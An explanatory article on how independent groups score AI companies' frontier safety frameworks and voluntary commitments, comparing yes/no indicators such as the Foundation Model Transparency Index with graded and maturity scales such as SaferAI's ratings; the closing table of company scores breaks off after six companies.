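# Yes/No Indicators and Maturity Scales for Scoring AI Companies' Safety Commitments

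## The commitments and what it means to score them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international summit on AI in Seoul. The summit's hosts, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea, announced them. The companies promised to assess the severe risks that their most capable models might pose, to say in advance how much risk would be too much, and to hold back any model whose risk they could not keep below that limit. Each also promised to publish a document explaining how it would do this.

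Most of the companies have since published such a document, and several independent groups now score the companies on what they wrote and, where evidence exists, on what they did. Some groups give each item one point or none, while others rate it on a scale with several levels. The same evidence can score quite differently under the two formats, so readers need to know which one produced a company's score to understand what it means.

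### What the companies promised

The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the original signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. The UK government's official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, which brings the total to twenty.

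The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The first five cover the first outcome, that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively. Signatories will assess risks across a model's life, including before release (I). They will set thresholds for intolerable risk (II), explain which mitigations will keep risk below those thresholds (III), set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it at all (IV), and keep investing in their ability to do all this (V). The second outcome is accountability, which requires companies to adhere to the first five paragraphs and assign people and resources to the job (VI). The third is transparency towards outsiders. Companies will report publicly on implementation, unless that would increase risk or give away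 commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society (VII), and they will explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in the process (VIII). The text sets no penalties and appoints no one to check compliance.

In Paragraph II, for example, the companies commit to setting out "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. A risk threshold here is a capability or level of risk at which a company says it will act, such as by adding safeguards or pausing work. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the point at which a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

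Paragraph II contains six requirements, which differ in force. Companies *will* set the thresholds and *will* assess whether a model has breached them, which includes monitoring how close it is. The other four requirements use *should*. The thresholds should reflect input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", and should fit the international agreements those governments have joined. Companies should accompany the thresholds with an explanation of how they decided on them and with specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. A note at the end of the text allows companies to define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of deployment, but adds that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A company that publishes a detailed list of dangerous capabilities without explaining how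 it chose them has therefore met only some of the requirements.

Each company committed to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Under the Seoul text, companies are also to use the framework to show that they have kept their other commitments, so a scorer reads it both as a promised document and as evidence about the other commitments.

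Twelve companies had published a safety framework by September 2026, the date of the latest count. That count comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collects every public version of the frameworks that Zhu could retrieve. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that studies how to evaluate advanced AI models, lists the same twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories, and two were among the four that joined later.

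Going by the dates in Zhu's corpus, the Seoul pledge can have prompted at most nine of the twelve, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its first four days before the summit. No company has joined the list since February 2025, when seven joined around the Paris deadline. Since then, companies have revised their existing frameworks, and Anthropic had reached its ninth version by July 2026. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly, but Zhu found that three quarters of the changes he traced between versions weakened or removed a commitment.

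### Existence, content and conduct

A scorer can ask whether a framework exists, what it contains, or whether the company acts on it. Public discussion has tended to address only the first question. One commentator complained in the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* that people credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with having safety plans but gave almost no attention to what the plans said or whether the companies followed them.

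Even deciding whether a company has a framework takes some judgement. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, identifies six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR includes neither among the twelve companies it counts as having a framework, but a more lenient scorer could count fourteen. Timing can also be hard to score. xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025 and the final version in August, so whether it met the Paris deadline depends on whether a draft counts.

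Z.ai is the hardest case. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its evidence sheet *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded Z.ai as having published a framework, with implementation in progress. At about the same time, METR listed Z.ai among the companies that had published nothing. By July 2026, the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also reported that Z.ai had no published framework. A document may have disappeared, or the Institute may have come to read the same material more strictly. In either case, a yes/no item would have changed from one to zero.

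Most of the scoring effort goes into content, and paragraph II shows why. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. A scorer who finds a threshold must still check the rest of paragraph II, including whether the company explains how it arrived at that threshold. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the Institute's evidence sheet on this subject, states that OpenAI had not included how it defined its thresholds. Yet OpenAI writes in its framework that it derives them from threat models, which are accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm, and that an internal safety group reviews and approves these threat models. Some readers could accept that as an explanation, while others could object that it describes a procedure without giving a reason for drawing the line at any particular place. The objection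 seems fair, because an outsider cannot tell from OpenAI's description why helping a novice counts as intolerable and helping an expert a little does not.

Most people care most about companies' conduct, but there is the least evidence about it. In its 2025 sheet on the Seoul commitments, the Future of Life Institute placed Anthropic and xAI in the top category, for frameworks that were "substantially implemented". It based both ratings on the companies' own survey answers. It rated Google DeepMind and Meta lower because the extent of their implementation was unclear, so those ratings reflect the available evidence and reveal little about behaviour. In its 2026 index, the Institute gave xAI an overall F and reported that the company had no procedure linking threshold breaches to deployment decisions. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume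 that official reports are truthful. The exceptions in paragraph VII make conduct even harder to assess, because they let a company withhold implementation details on grounds of risk or commercial sensitivity without breaking its promise.

This third question now has legal consequences in California, where Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed the twelve documents in detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. If a framework is worded too loosely for a scorer to tell whether the company has kept to it, a court may well have the same trouble.

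### The terms of scoring

A *yes/no indicator* earns 1 if the evidence meets a stated condition and 0 if it does not. For paragraph II, the condition might be that the company has published at least one threshold for intolerable risk. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, consists of these indicators.

Every such item needs a *passing bar*, the minimum evidence for a "yes". In one passage of its framework, G42, an Abu Dhabi company, sets its biological threshold where a model's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats". That wording would pass a low bar, but probably not one that requires a threshold an outsider could test. A second, more concrete passage describes a model that enables a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, so the result can also depend on which passage the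 scorer relies on.

A *graded scale* is any scale with more than two ordered levels, including letter grades and percentages. An item scored on a graded scale is a criterion. Paragraph II might earn 0 for no threshold, 1 for a threshold in general terms, 2 for one that specifies a capability, and 3 for one that also comes with a test and a reason. The wording attached to each number is its *level description*. Level descriptions separate adjacent levels as the passing bar separates yes from no, so this scale has three boundaries to define instead of one. For example, someone has to decide where "general terms" end and "specifies a capability" begins.

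A *maturity scale* is a graded scale whose levels describe how developed and established a practice is. For paragraph II, a company would be at the lowest level if it had no thresholds, at a middle level if it had written them down, and at the top level if it tested every new model against them and revised them based on the results. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, used levels from 0 to 5 before it moved to percentages. Letter grades from a panel of experts are also a graded scale, but they are not a maturity scale because a B doesn't describe how far along a practice is.

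The *benchmark* is whatever the scorer measures the company against, which may be the words of its promise or an outside standard of good practice. Until June 2026, a published xAI criterion for deploying a system was that the model should give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. This criterion does rather well on one point when scored against the words of paragraph II, since anyone with the test can assess whether a model has breached it. Stelling and colleagues use an outside standard adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under that standard, a company should show why meeting its thresholds keeps the remaining risk acceptable, which is hard to do for a threshold that allows dishonest answers almost half the time.

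The promise can also be the stricter benchmark. Paragraph IV contains no exception for what competitors do, but the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on competitors' actions.

The scoring format determines what a headline score means. A company that scores 60% on equally weighted yes/no indicators has met 60% of them, but the score doesn't show how narrowly it passed or failed each one. A company that scores 60% on a graded scale may be middling throughout, or excellent on some criteria and absent on others. Neither percentage, nor a letter grade, shows what share of its promises a company has kept. Anthropic's scores from two assessments look very different, though both covered much the same topics. Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, gave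 its framework 34%, the highest of the twelve. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index used indicators developed by SaferAI but left the scoring to a panel of experts who chose their own weights, and Anthropic received a B-. Anthropic had rewritten its framework between the two assessments, so the difference may partly reflect those changes.

At the other end of that table, the panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks, though by the Institute's account neither had published one. DeepSeek and Mistral, which had not published one either, got an F. The Institute says the two D- grades largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment. On a yes/no indicator for a published framework, all four would get a zero.

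## How yes/no indicators work

The Foundation Model Transparency Index consists of 100 yes/no indicators, and a company's score is the number it passes. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities launched the index in 2023 and published the third edition in December 2025. It covers developers of foundation models, the general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. Only a few of the indicators relate to the Seoul commitments, but the index's procedure matters for scoring promises because a team that included two of the index's researchers later adapted that procedure to the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House.

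### From indicator to total

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives each indicator a name, a short definition (usually a question), notes on what a company must disclose to pass, and an example of a sufficient disclosure. The notes are printed in full in each company's published report, such as the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. To pass the indicator on data size, for example, a developer must report how much data it trained on, in suitable units and to one significant figure, separately for text, images and other types. The example answer gives 3 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of text, a million images and 500,000 hours of audio. A company that reported only "trillions of tokens" would presumably fail.

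In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as usage policies and whistleblower protection.

The team has gathered evidence differently for each edition. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), the first edition, drew on information that ten developers had themselves made public by 15 September 2023. In 2024 the team asked companies to submit reports covering all 100 indicators, and on average each company disclosed information it had not previously made public on 16.6 of them. For 2025 only seven companies agreed to write reports. The team compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic, using manual searches and the results of an AI agent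 that searched the same kinds of source.

People can easily miss relevant disclosures. When Wan and colleagues compared the two searches, the agent had found relevant material that the team overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company, and had missed material that the team found on eight. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so people had to check its findings. If nobody finds a company's disclosure, the company scores zero on a yes/no indicator, just as if it had disclosed nothing.

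Two team members then independently score each company on each indicator, giving a source and a written justification for every score. If their scores differ, they discuss the case until they agree. The 2025 edition had 1,300 pairs of scores for 13 companies, and 89% of the pairs matched.

Each company sees its scores before publication and can contest them. Bommasani and colleagues report that in 2023, eight of the ten companies contested about nine scores each and gained 1.25 points on average. Many of the objections came from misunderstandings of a definition or a justification, which helped the team improve its wording. The effect was larger in 2025, when companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators each and the average score rose by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. That increase combines corrected oversights with information that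 companies supplied in response, so it isn't an error rate. A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into answering. Wan and colleagues accept this, and note that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher.

The final score is an unweighted sum of one point per indicator, so topics with more indicators count for more. Twelve of the 2025 indicators cover how a developer acquires its training data, five cover risks and their evaluation, and one covers risk thresholds. A company can therefore gain far more points by explaining where its data comes from than by publishing the thresholds that paragraph II of the Seoul text requires. That may be reasonable in an index of transparency, but it makes the total hard to use as a measure of whether companies keep their safety promises.

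### One indicator from definition to score

Indicator 58, "Risk thresholds", is the closest match to paragraph II. Its definition is the question "Are risk thresholds disclosed?" The notes require a developer to explain which harmful outcomes it scores, broadly how it scores them, and what would lead it to block, delay or change a release. In the example answer, an imaginary company sets its threshold for biological risk at a model's ability to create bioweapons autonomously. The company rates its current models "medium" because they could speed up a skilled practitioner's work but not do it alone, and it would delay any model that scored higher.

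The evidence for Anthropic's Claude 4 models comes from four company sources, including the Responsible Scaling Policy and the system card, which describes the models and their testing. The passages Stanford CRFM quotes cover all three requirements reasonably well. One harmful outcome is a model that significantly helps people with basic scientific or technical training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. One internal team tests for the relevant capabilities to decide whether a model is close to a threshold, and a second team reviews and criticises the findings. Anthropic uses the thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protections, and it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard than Claude Sonnet 4.

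Anthropic received the point. The justification is a single sentence stating that the developer discloses its risk thresholds. It repeats the result without matching the evidence to the three requirements, so a reader who doubts the score has to return to the quoted passages and redo the reasoning. Other justifications in the same report are more useful. For example, Anthropic got a zero on methods of processing data partly because it introduced its list of methods with "including", which left the scorers unsure whether the list was complete.

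Under the notes for indicator 58, a developer can also earn the point by disclosing that it does not consider explicit risk thresholds when it releases a model. This makes sense in an index of transparency, since the public learns something either way. But if the company had signed the Seoul commitments, the same statement would come close to admitting that it had broken paragraph II. Similarly, a company passes indicator 100, on commitments to governments, by publishing a full list of the commitments it has made. The example answer names the Seoul commitments, but the company does not have to show that it has kept any of the commitments it lists. Anyone using the index's scores to judge companies' promises would need to check what each "yes" was for.

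### Why the index uses only 0 and 1

Bommasani and colleagues give three reasons for binary scoring. It simplifies the work, because a researcher only has to decide whether the evidence meets a single threshold. A narrow criterion makes the initial scoring less subjective. Simple indicators also overlap less, so each one assesses a distinct aspect of transparency.

The claims about simplicity and subjectivity seem right as long as the passing bar is clear, but applying it can still take close reading. One 2025 indicator requires developers to state which of several methods they use to acquire data, such as crawling the web, licensing data or generating it with other models. Anthropic passed with a statement that it trained Claude 4 on public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and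 data it generated itself. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records a zero for OpenAI on the same indicator. OpenAI had written that its training data was diverse, "including" public information from the internet and information from third-party partners, users, human trainers and researchers.

The two lists look similar. Their scores most likely differ because of the word "including" again, which leaves it unclear whether OpenAI's list is complete. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows that Google also got a zero, after writing that it used "most of these industry methods" and describing several kinds of data in its training sets. All three scores are defensible, but if one of them depended on a single word, choosing between 0 and 1 can be harder than it sounds.

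Binary scoring has not removed all the overlap between indicators. Indicator 35 requires a developer to disclose several basic properties of its model, including its architecture (overall structure). Indicator 36 requires a description of the architecture detailed enough for an outsider to implement the model. Anthropic, which keeps its architecture secret, complained that Indicator 36 felt duplicative. The complaint is reasonable, since any company that keeps its architecture secret will fail both.

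Bommasani and colleagues concede that binary scoring may leave out valuable information that a more complex scheme could capture. A yes/no score doesn't show, for example, how much a company disclosed. On the indicator about people who produce training data, Stanford CRFM acknowledged that Anthropic had provided "significant information" about labour protections, but gave the company a zero because it had disclosed nothing about pay. On the next indicator, about sources of synthetic data, Anthropic declined to disclose anything and also got a zero. Two companies that differed this much on a single indicator would get the same score for it.

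Anthropic objected to this on indicator 35. It had disclosed the types of input and output its models handle, but not the models' size or architecture. It argued that it should either receive the point or have the indicator split into parts, so that the score would reflect what it had shared, but the score stayed at zero.

### Scores from 2023 to 2025

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

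| Edition | Companies scored | Main evidence | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Team's search of company publications | 37 | 54 (Meta) |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven company reports, six by the team | 41 | 95 (IBM) |

Stanford CRFM's summary of its results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that companies scored lower on average than in 2024. Some companies became more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. However, the team also replaced more than half of the indicators and made several others stricter, so the lower average does not by itself show how much companies' behaviour changed.

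In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. On average, companies disclosed least about the resources behind their models, passing 9 of 34 indicators, and most about use and policies, passing 18 of 36.

A high total on the index does not mean that a company has a safety framework. IBM ranked first but is not on METR's list of companies with frameworks, while xAI is on the list and tied for last. The index covers much more than severe risks, so this mismatch is not a flaw.

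The results for individual indicators are probably more useful to companies than the total. In 2023 the best company passed only 54 indicators, but between them, the companies passed 82 different indicators. A developer could therefore look up which disclosures its competitors had already made. Bommasani and colleagues argue that such disclosures are unlikely to seriously damage a business.

### Scoring a promise in its own words

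In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included having people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protecting unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, developing watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated audio and images, and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do. As with the Seoul text, nobody had the job of checking whether the companies complied.

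Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the pledge into a yes/no scorecard. They divided its eight commitments into 30 indicators, two to seven per commitment, each a verbatim excerpt from the pledge. Two authors independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, which gives 480 scores, and recorded a source and a supporting quotation for each. Where they disagreed, the whole team discussed the score. The team chose yes/no indicators for much the same reasons the index uses them, and also to make each part small enough for someone to decide whether the evidence on it was sufficient.

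OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Apple came last with four, or 13%, but it had signed only five months before the authors stopped collecting evidence. The average score was 53%. Every company passed the indicator on reporting its models' capabilities, which companies have commercial reasons to do, and none passed the one on helping citizens understand the technology.

The companies' ranking depends slightly on how the points are added up. Google passed 23 indicators and Microsoft 22, so Google ranks higher overall. Wang and colleagues also publish an average for each commitment, and if all eight commitments count equally, Microsoft leads by 74% to 72%. Google did better on public reporting, which has seven indicators, while Microsoft did better on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which has only two.

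Wang and colleagues gave a zero if they found no relevant document, or if the documents they found did not show that the company had done what the excerpt describes. A zero therefore does not mean that the company broke its promise. The study used only what companies had published about themselves, but the companies never promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. Some also have good reasons to withhold it, especially details of how they protect their model weights. A low score shows that the public cannot confirm much of what a company promised, which is a fair criticism of a public pledge.

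Verbatim indicators use wording the companies agreed to, so the companies can hardly complain that researchers invented the standard. Readers can also trace every point back to a particular phrase in the pledge.

The disadvantage is that the indicators are as vague as the pledge. In one sentence, the companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Each became a separate indicator, including "Protect children". Wang and colleagues point out that a company could do this by moderating AI-generated abuse material or by monitoring how young children use its models, which are very different kinds of protection. Without guidance from the White House, they set a low bar and gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour worked against those steps. They gave Meta the point for partnering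 with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, though they note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Meta's "yes" therefore means that it has taken some steps to protect children, which is much less than most readers would assume.

The authors were far stricter about trust and safety teams. They required a company to identify such a team and show that it gives the team adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, whereas most of the companies passed the indicator on protecting children. Both phrases come from the same sentence and seem about equally vague, so much of the difference must come from how strictly the authors scored each one. Using the pledge's own words establishes what a company is scored on, but the scorer still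 has to decide how much evidence is enough.

Deciding what counts as a yes sometimes adds a condition to the promise. The companies pledged to work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. Meta says it has done this by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information beyond what a company makes public. This reading seems sensible because public reporting is a separate commitment, but the condition is not in the pledge.

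The pledge also contains promises that do not apply to every company that signed it. Four indicators concern labels for AI-generated audio and images, but half of the sixteen companies have models that do not produce either. Anthropic, one of these companies, received all four points by default. Without those indicators, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%. The difference is small for Anthropic but would be larger for a company with few other points.

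The study's evidence ends on 31 December 2024, and the scores refer to each company's flagship model at that date. They don't reflect anything a company has published or stopped doing since then, so the safety frameworks that companies published around the Paris deadline earned no points.

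## How maturity scales and other graded scales work

Maturity scales come from software engineering, where buyers wanted to judge, before hiring a contractor, whether it could deliver a working system. Software projects often ran very late and cost twice as much as planned. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University blamed this mainly on poor management and developed a scale that describes how well an organisation manages its software work.

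*Capability Maturity Model* (1993), which sets out version 1.1 of the scale, traces the idea to Philip Crosby's 1979 book *Quality Is Free*, which described five stages in adopting good quality management. Watts Humphrey's team at IBM adapted the stages to software. Humphrey brought the adapted stages to Carnegie Mellon in 1986 and added the concept of maturity levels.

### Five levels of maturity

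At level 1 (initial), an organisation develops software in an ad hoc way and depends on talented individuals. At level 2 (repeatable), it plans its projects and tracks their cost and schedule well enough to repeat earlier successes on similar work. At level 3 (defined), the whole organisation has a documented standard process, which each project adapts to its needs. At level 4 (managed), it measures the quality of its process and products and uses the measurements to control both. At level 5 (optimizing), it also uses the measurements to keep improving the process.

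The levels describe how an organisation works, so a low level does not mean its products are bad. Level 1 organisations often produce working software, but they may not be able to do it again once the people responsible have left.

Each level above the first has its own requirements, known as key process areas. Level 2 has six, including project planning and quality assurance, and level 3 has seven, including staff training and peer review. The top two levels add another five. To reach a level, an organisation must satisfy every area at that level and all the levels below it. A company with excellent peer reviews but no project planning therefore stays at level 1. The reasoning is that later practices depend on earlier ones, because people under deadline pressure tend to abandon good engineering practices if management is undisciplined.

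Appraisers gave each software contractor a questionnaire, then visited the site, interviewed staff and read internal documents. They had much better evidence than today's scorers of AI companies, who rely mostly on published documents.

Levels 4 and 5 of the software scale were less well founded, because so few software organisations had reached them by 1993 that their definitions relied partly on analogies with other industries. SaferAI later took much the same approach for AI.

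### Minimum or average

This all-or-nothing approach is usually called a *staged* rating. The model's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration, kept it but added a *continuous* version that rates each process area separately. *CMMI-SE/SW/IPPD, v1.1* lists six levels for each area, from 0 (incomplete) to 5 (optimizing). An organisation might get a 3 for planning and a 1 for managing suppliers. Separate ratings show where the weaknesses are, but according to Microsoft's *Background to Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI)*, the single overall level is what most managers understand. Appraisers can therefore convert the separate ratings into one of the five stages.

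Several ratings can be combined into one score in different ways, and the choice of method can change which company ranks higher. Suppose one AI company scores 4 for testing its models, 4 for safeguards and 1 for governance, while a second scores 2 on all three. The first company ranks higher if the ratings are averaged (3 against 2), but the second ranks higher if each company's lowest rating is used (2 against 1).

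An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which is reasonable if each area contributes to safety on its own. Using the lowest score makes more sense if one weak area can make the others ineffective. For example, good tests achieve little if nobody has the authority to stop a release after a bad result. A staged rating works much like using the lowest score, since a single unmet requirement keeps the whole organisation at a lower level.

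The minimum has drawbacks too. The first company could raise both of its 4s to 5s without changing its result. The result also depends entirely on one rating, so a scorer's mistake in that rating has a large effect.

### SaferAI's first ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, when most of the Seoul signatories had not yet written a safety framework. It rated six companies from 0 to 5 on three dimensions: how they identify risks, how they decide what level of risk is acceptable and check whether a model exceeds it, and how they reduce risks. A 0 meant that risk management practices were non-existent, and SaferAI called grades above 4 "strong".

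No company came close to the top score in SaferAI's ratings. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported that Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", and Meta and Mistral "very weak". xAI got 0 because, according to SaferAI's founder Siméon Campos, it had published almost nothing about risk management.

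The companies did worst on *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk a company says it will accept. SaferAI wanted companies to state it as a number that combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and none did. SaferAI argued that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it sets a capability threshold, whether or not it says so. Two people may agree that a model, even with its safeguards, has a 5% chance of contributing to a million deaths, but disagree about whether that risk is acceptable. No capability test can settle their disagreement, but a stated risk tolerance would at least make clear what they disagree about.

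SaferAI's first ratings left out corporate governance. SaferAI thought governance was important but worried about counting it twice, because good governance should already improve a company's performance on everything else. The next version included it anyway, as a quarter of the total.

### Sixty-five criteria and seven levels

In July 2025 SaferAI released new percentage ratings. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described a scale on which 0% means a framework does not mention a principle and 100% means exemplary practice. Anthropic came first again, with 35%, but this time SaferAI rated no company better than "weak".

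Stelling and colleagues later described the method in full and applied it to all twelve published frameworks. They scored only the frameworks, whereas the 2024 ratings had also drawn on other public documents, such as system cards and research papers. They made this change partly because large companies publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage, and partly because a research paper may describe something a company did once, while a framework commits it to a continuing practice.

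The method groups 65 criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. *Risk identification* covers how a company finds risks, including unfamiliar ones, and works out how they could lead to harm. *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers the company's risk tolerance and the measurements that show whether it is staying within that tolerance. Ideally, a measurable sign of danger triggers a measurable standard for safeguards. For instance, if a model reached a certain score on a test of hacking ability, the company might have to show that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around its safeguards succeed. *Risk treatment* covers the safeguards, including security against model theft, and whether they keep working. *Risk governance* covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company tells outsiders.

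Each criterion has a checklist of what the framework should contain. For example, one criterion is that a company defines its risk tolerance at least in words. Its checklist requires the framework to clearly state the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, such as an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for biological weapons. The framework can describe a scenario instead of giving a number.

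The scorer then picks one of seven levels. The level descriptions below are shortened, and the examples come from several different criteria.

| Level | Level description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No mention at all | Seven companies, on involving internal auditors |
| 10% | A minimal reference with almost no detail | Google DeepMind refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it |
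| 25% | Some evidence of thought, but sparse detail | Microsoft mentions a role similar to an executive risk officer but does not describe it in detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps | xAI sets a limit for harm from misuse but none for loss of control |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps | Meta describes the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each area of risk |
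| 90% | Comprehensive detail that covers nuances and edge cases | Naver sets evaluations for every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold |
| 100% | Exemplary in every respect | Anthropic ties the frequency of evaluations to both fixed intervals and changes in computing power |

The same seven descriptions are used for very different criteria, and they sometimes fit only loosely. The description for 90% refers to "mastery of the subject", which is hard to apply to a schedule for evaluations. Several descriptions also mention how thoroughly a company has implemented a practice, but the scorers read only frameworks, so they can only judge how thoroughly the framework describes it.

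The levels are also unevenly spaced. Adjacent levels are 10 points apart at either end of the scale, 25 in the middle and 15 in between. Stelling and colleagues wanted more precision at the extremes, where, for example, a scorer has to tell a bare mention from no mention. A framework that gave every item only a bare mention would score 10%, but it would score 17% if the seven levels were evenly spaced. Since most frameworks score low on most criteria, even spacing would probably raise most companies' totals.

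The 1993 software model avoided this problem by using an *ordinal scale*, in which the numbers rank the levels but don't measure the distance between them. Anyone who averages the levels has to choose those distances, because an average depends on them.

Firm commitments score higher than discretionary language such as "we may consider". Companies also earn credit for describing a process, but the quality of that process is not assessed. Where a company can achieve the same thing in different ways, its score is sometimes based on the better one. For example, a company with weak internal evaluations can still get full marks if outsiders carry out strong ones.

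One researcher assigned the initial scores for governance, another assigned those for the other three dimensions, and two more checked them. Each of the 780 scores, covering twelve companies on 65 criteria, was published with quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement. A company that disagrees with its total can therefore find the judgements behind it, which it could not do if it were given only a label like "weak".

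### From criteria to a total

The total is a weighted average:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each *s* is a score, each *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. SaferAI's researchers chose the weights by judging how important each criterion is for managing risk. They apply the formula first to small groups of criteria and then to larger ones.

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a score sheet from July 2025 whose criteria closely match SaferAI's, shows how this works. OpenAI scored 50%, 10% and 0% on three equally weighted criteria about defining its risk tolerance, for an average of 20%. It scored 0% for the process by which it set the tolerance. The definition counts for 80% of this group and the process for 20%, so OpenAI's score for setting a risk tolerance was:

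0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 0% = 16%

That group makes up 35% of its dimension, which makes up 25% of the overall score. OpenAI's 16% for that group therefore added only 1.4 points.

A criterion's share of the total score is the product of the weights at each stage. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) gives 50% of a group to covering the risks already known from the literature. The group is 40% of its dimension, and the dimension is 25% of the total, so this criterion is worth 5 points out of 100. Consulting the public or regulators about risk tolerance is worth just under 1 point. If all 65 criteria counted equally, each would be worth about 1.5 points.

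SaferAI's weights make its priorities explicit, unlike the unweighted sum in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. That seems better, although a reader who cares a lot about public consultation may well disagree with the weights.

The last stage is simple, because the four dimensions count equally. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 26% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, 41% for risk treatment and 49% for risk governance:

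(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25

This rounds to the 34% they report. The table shows their scores for all twelve companies, with an added final column for each company's lowest dimension score.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 28% |
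| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% | 7% |
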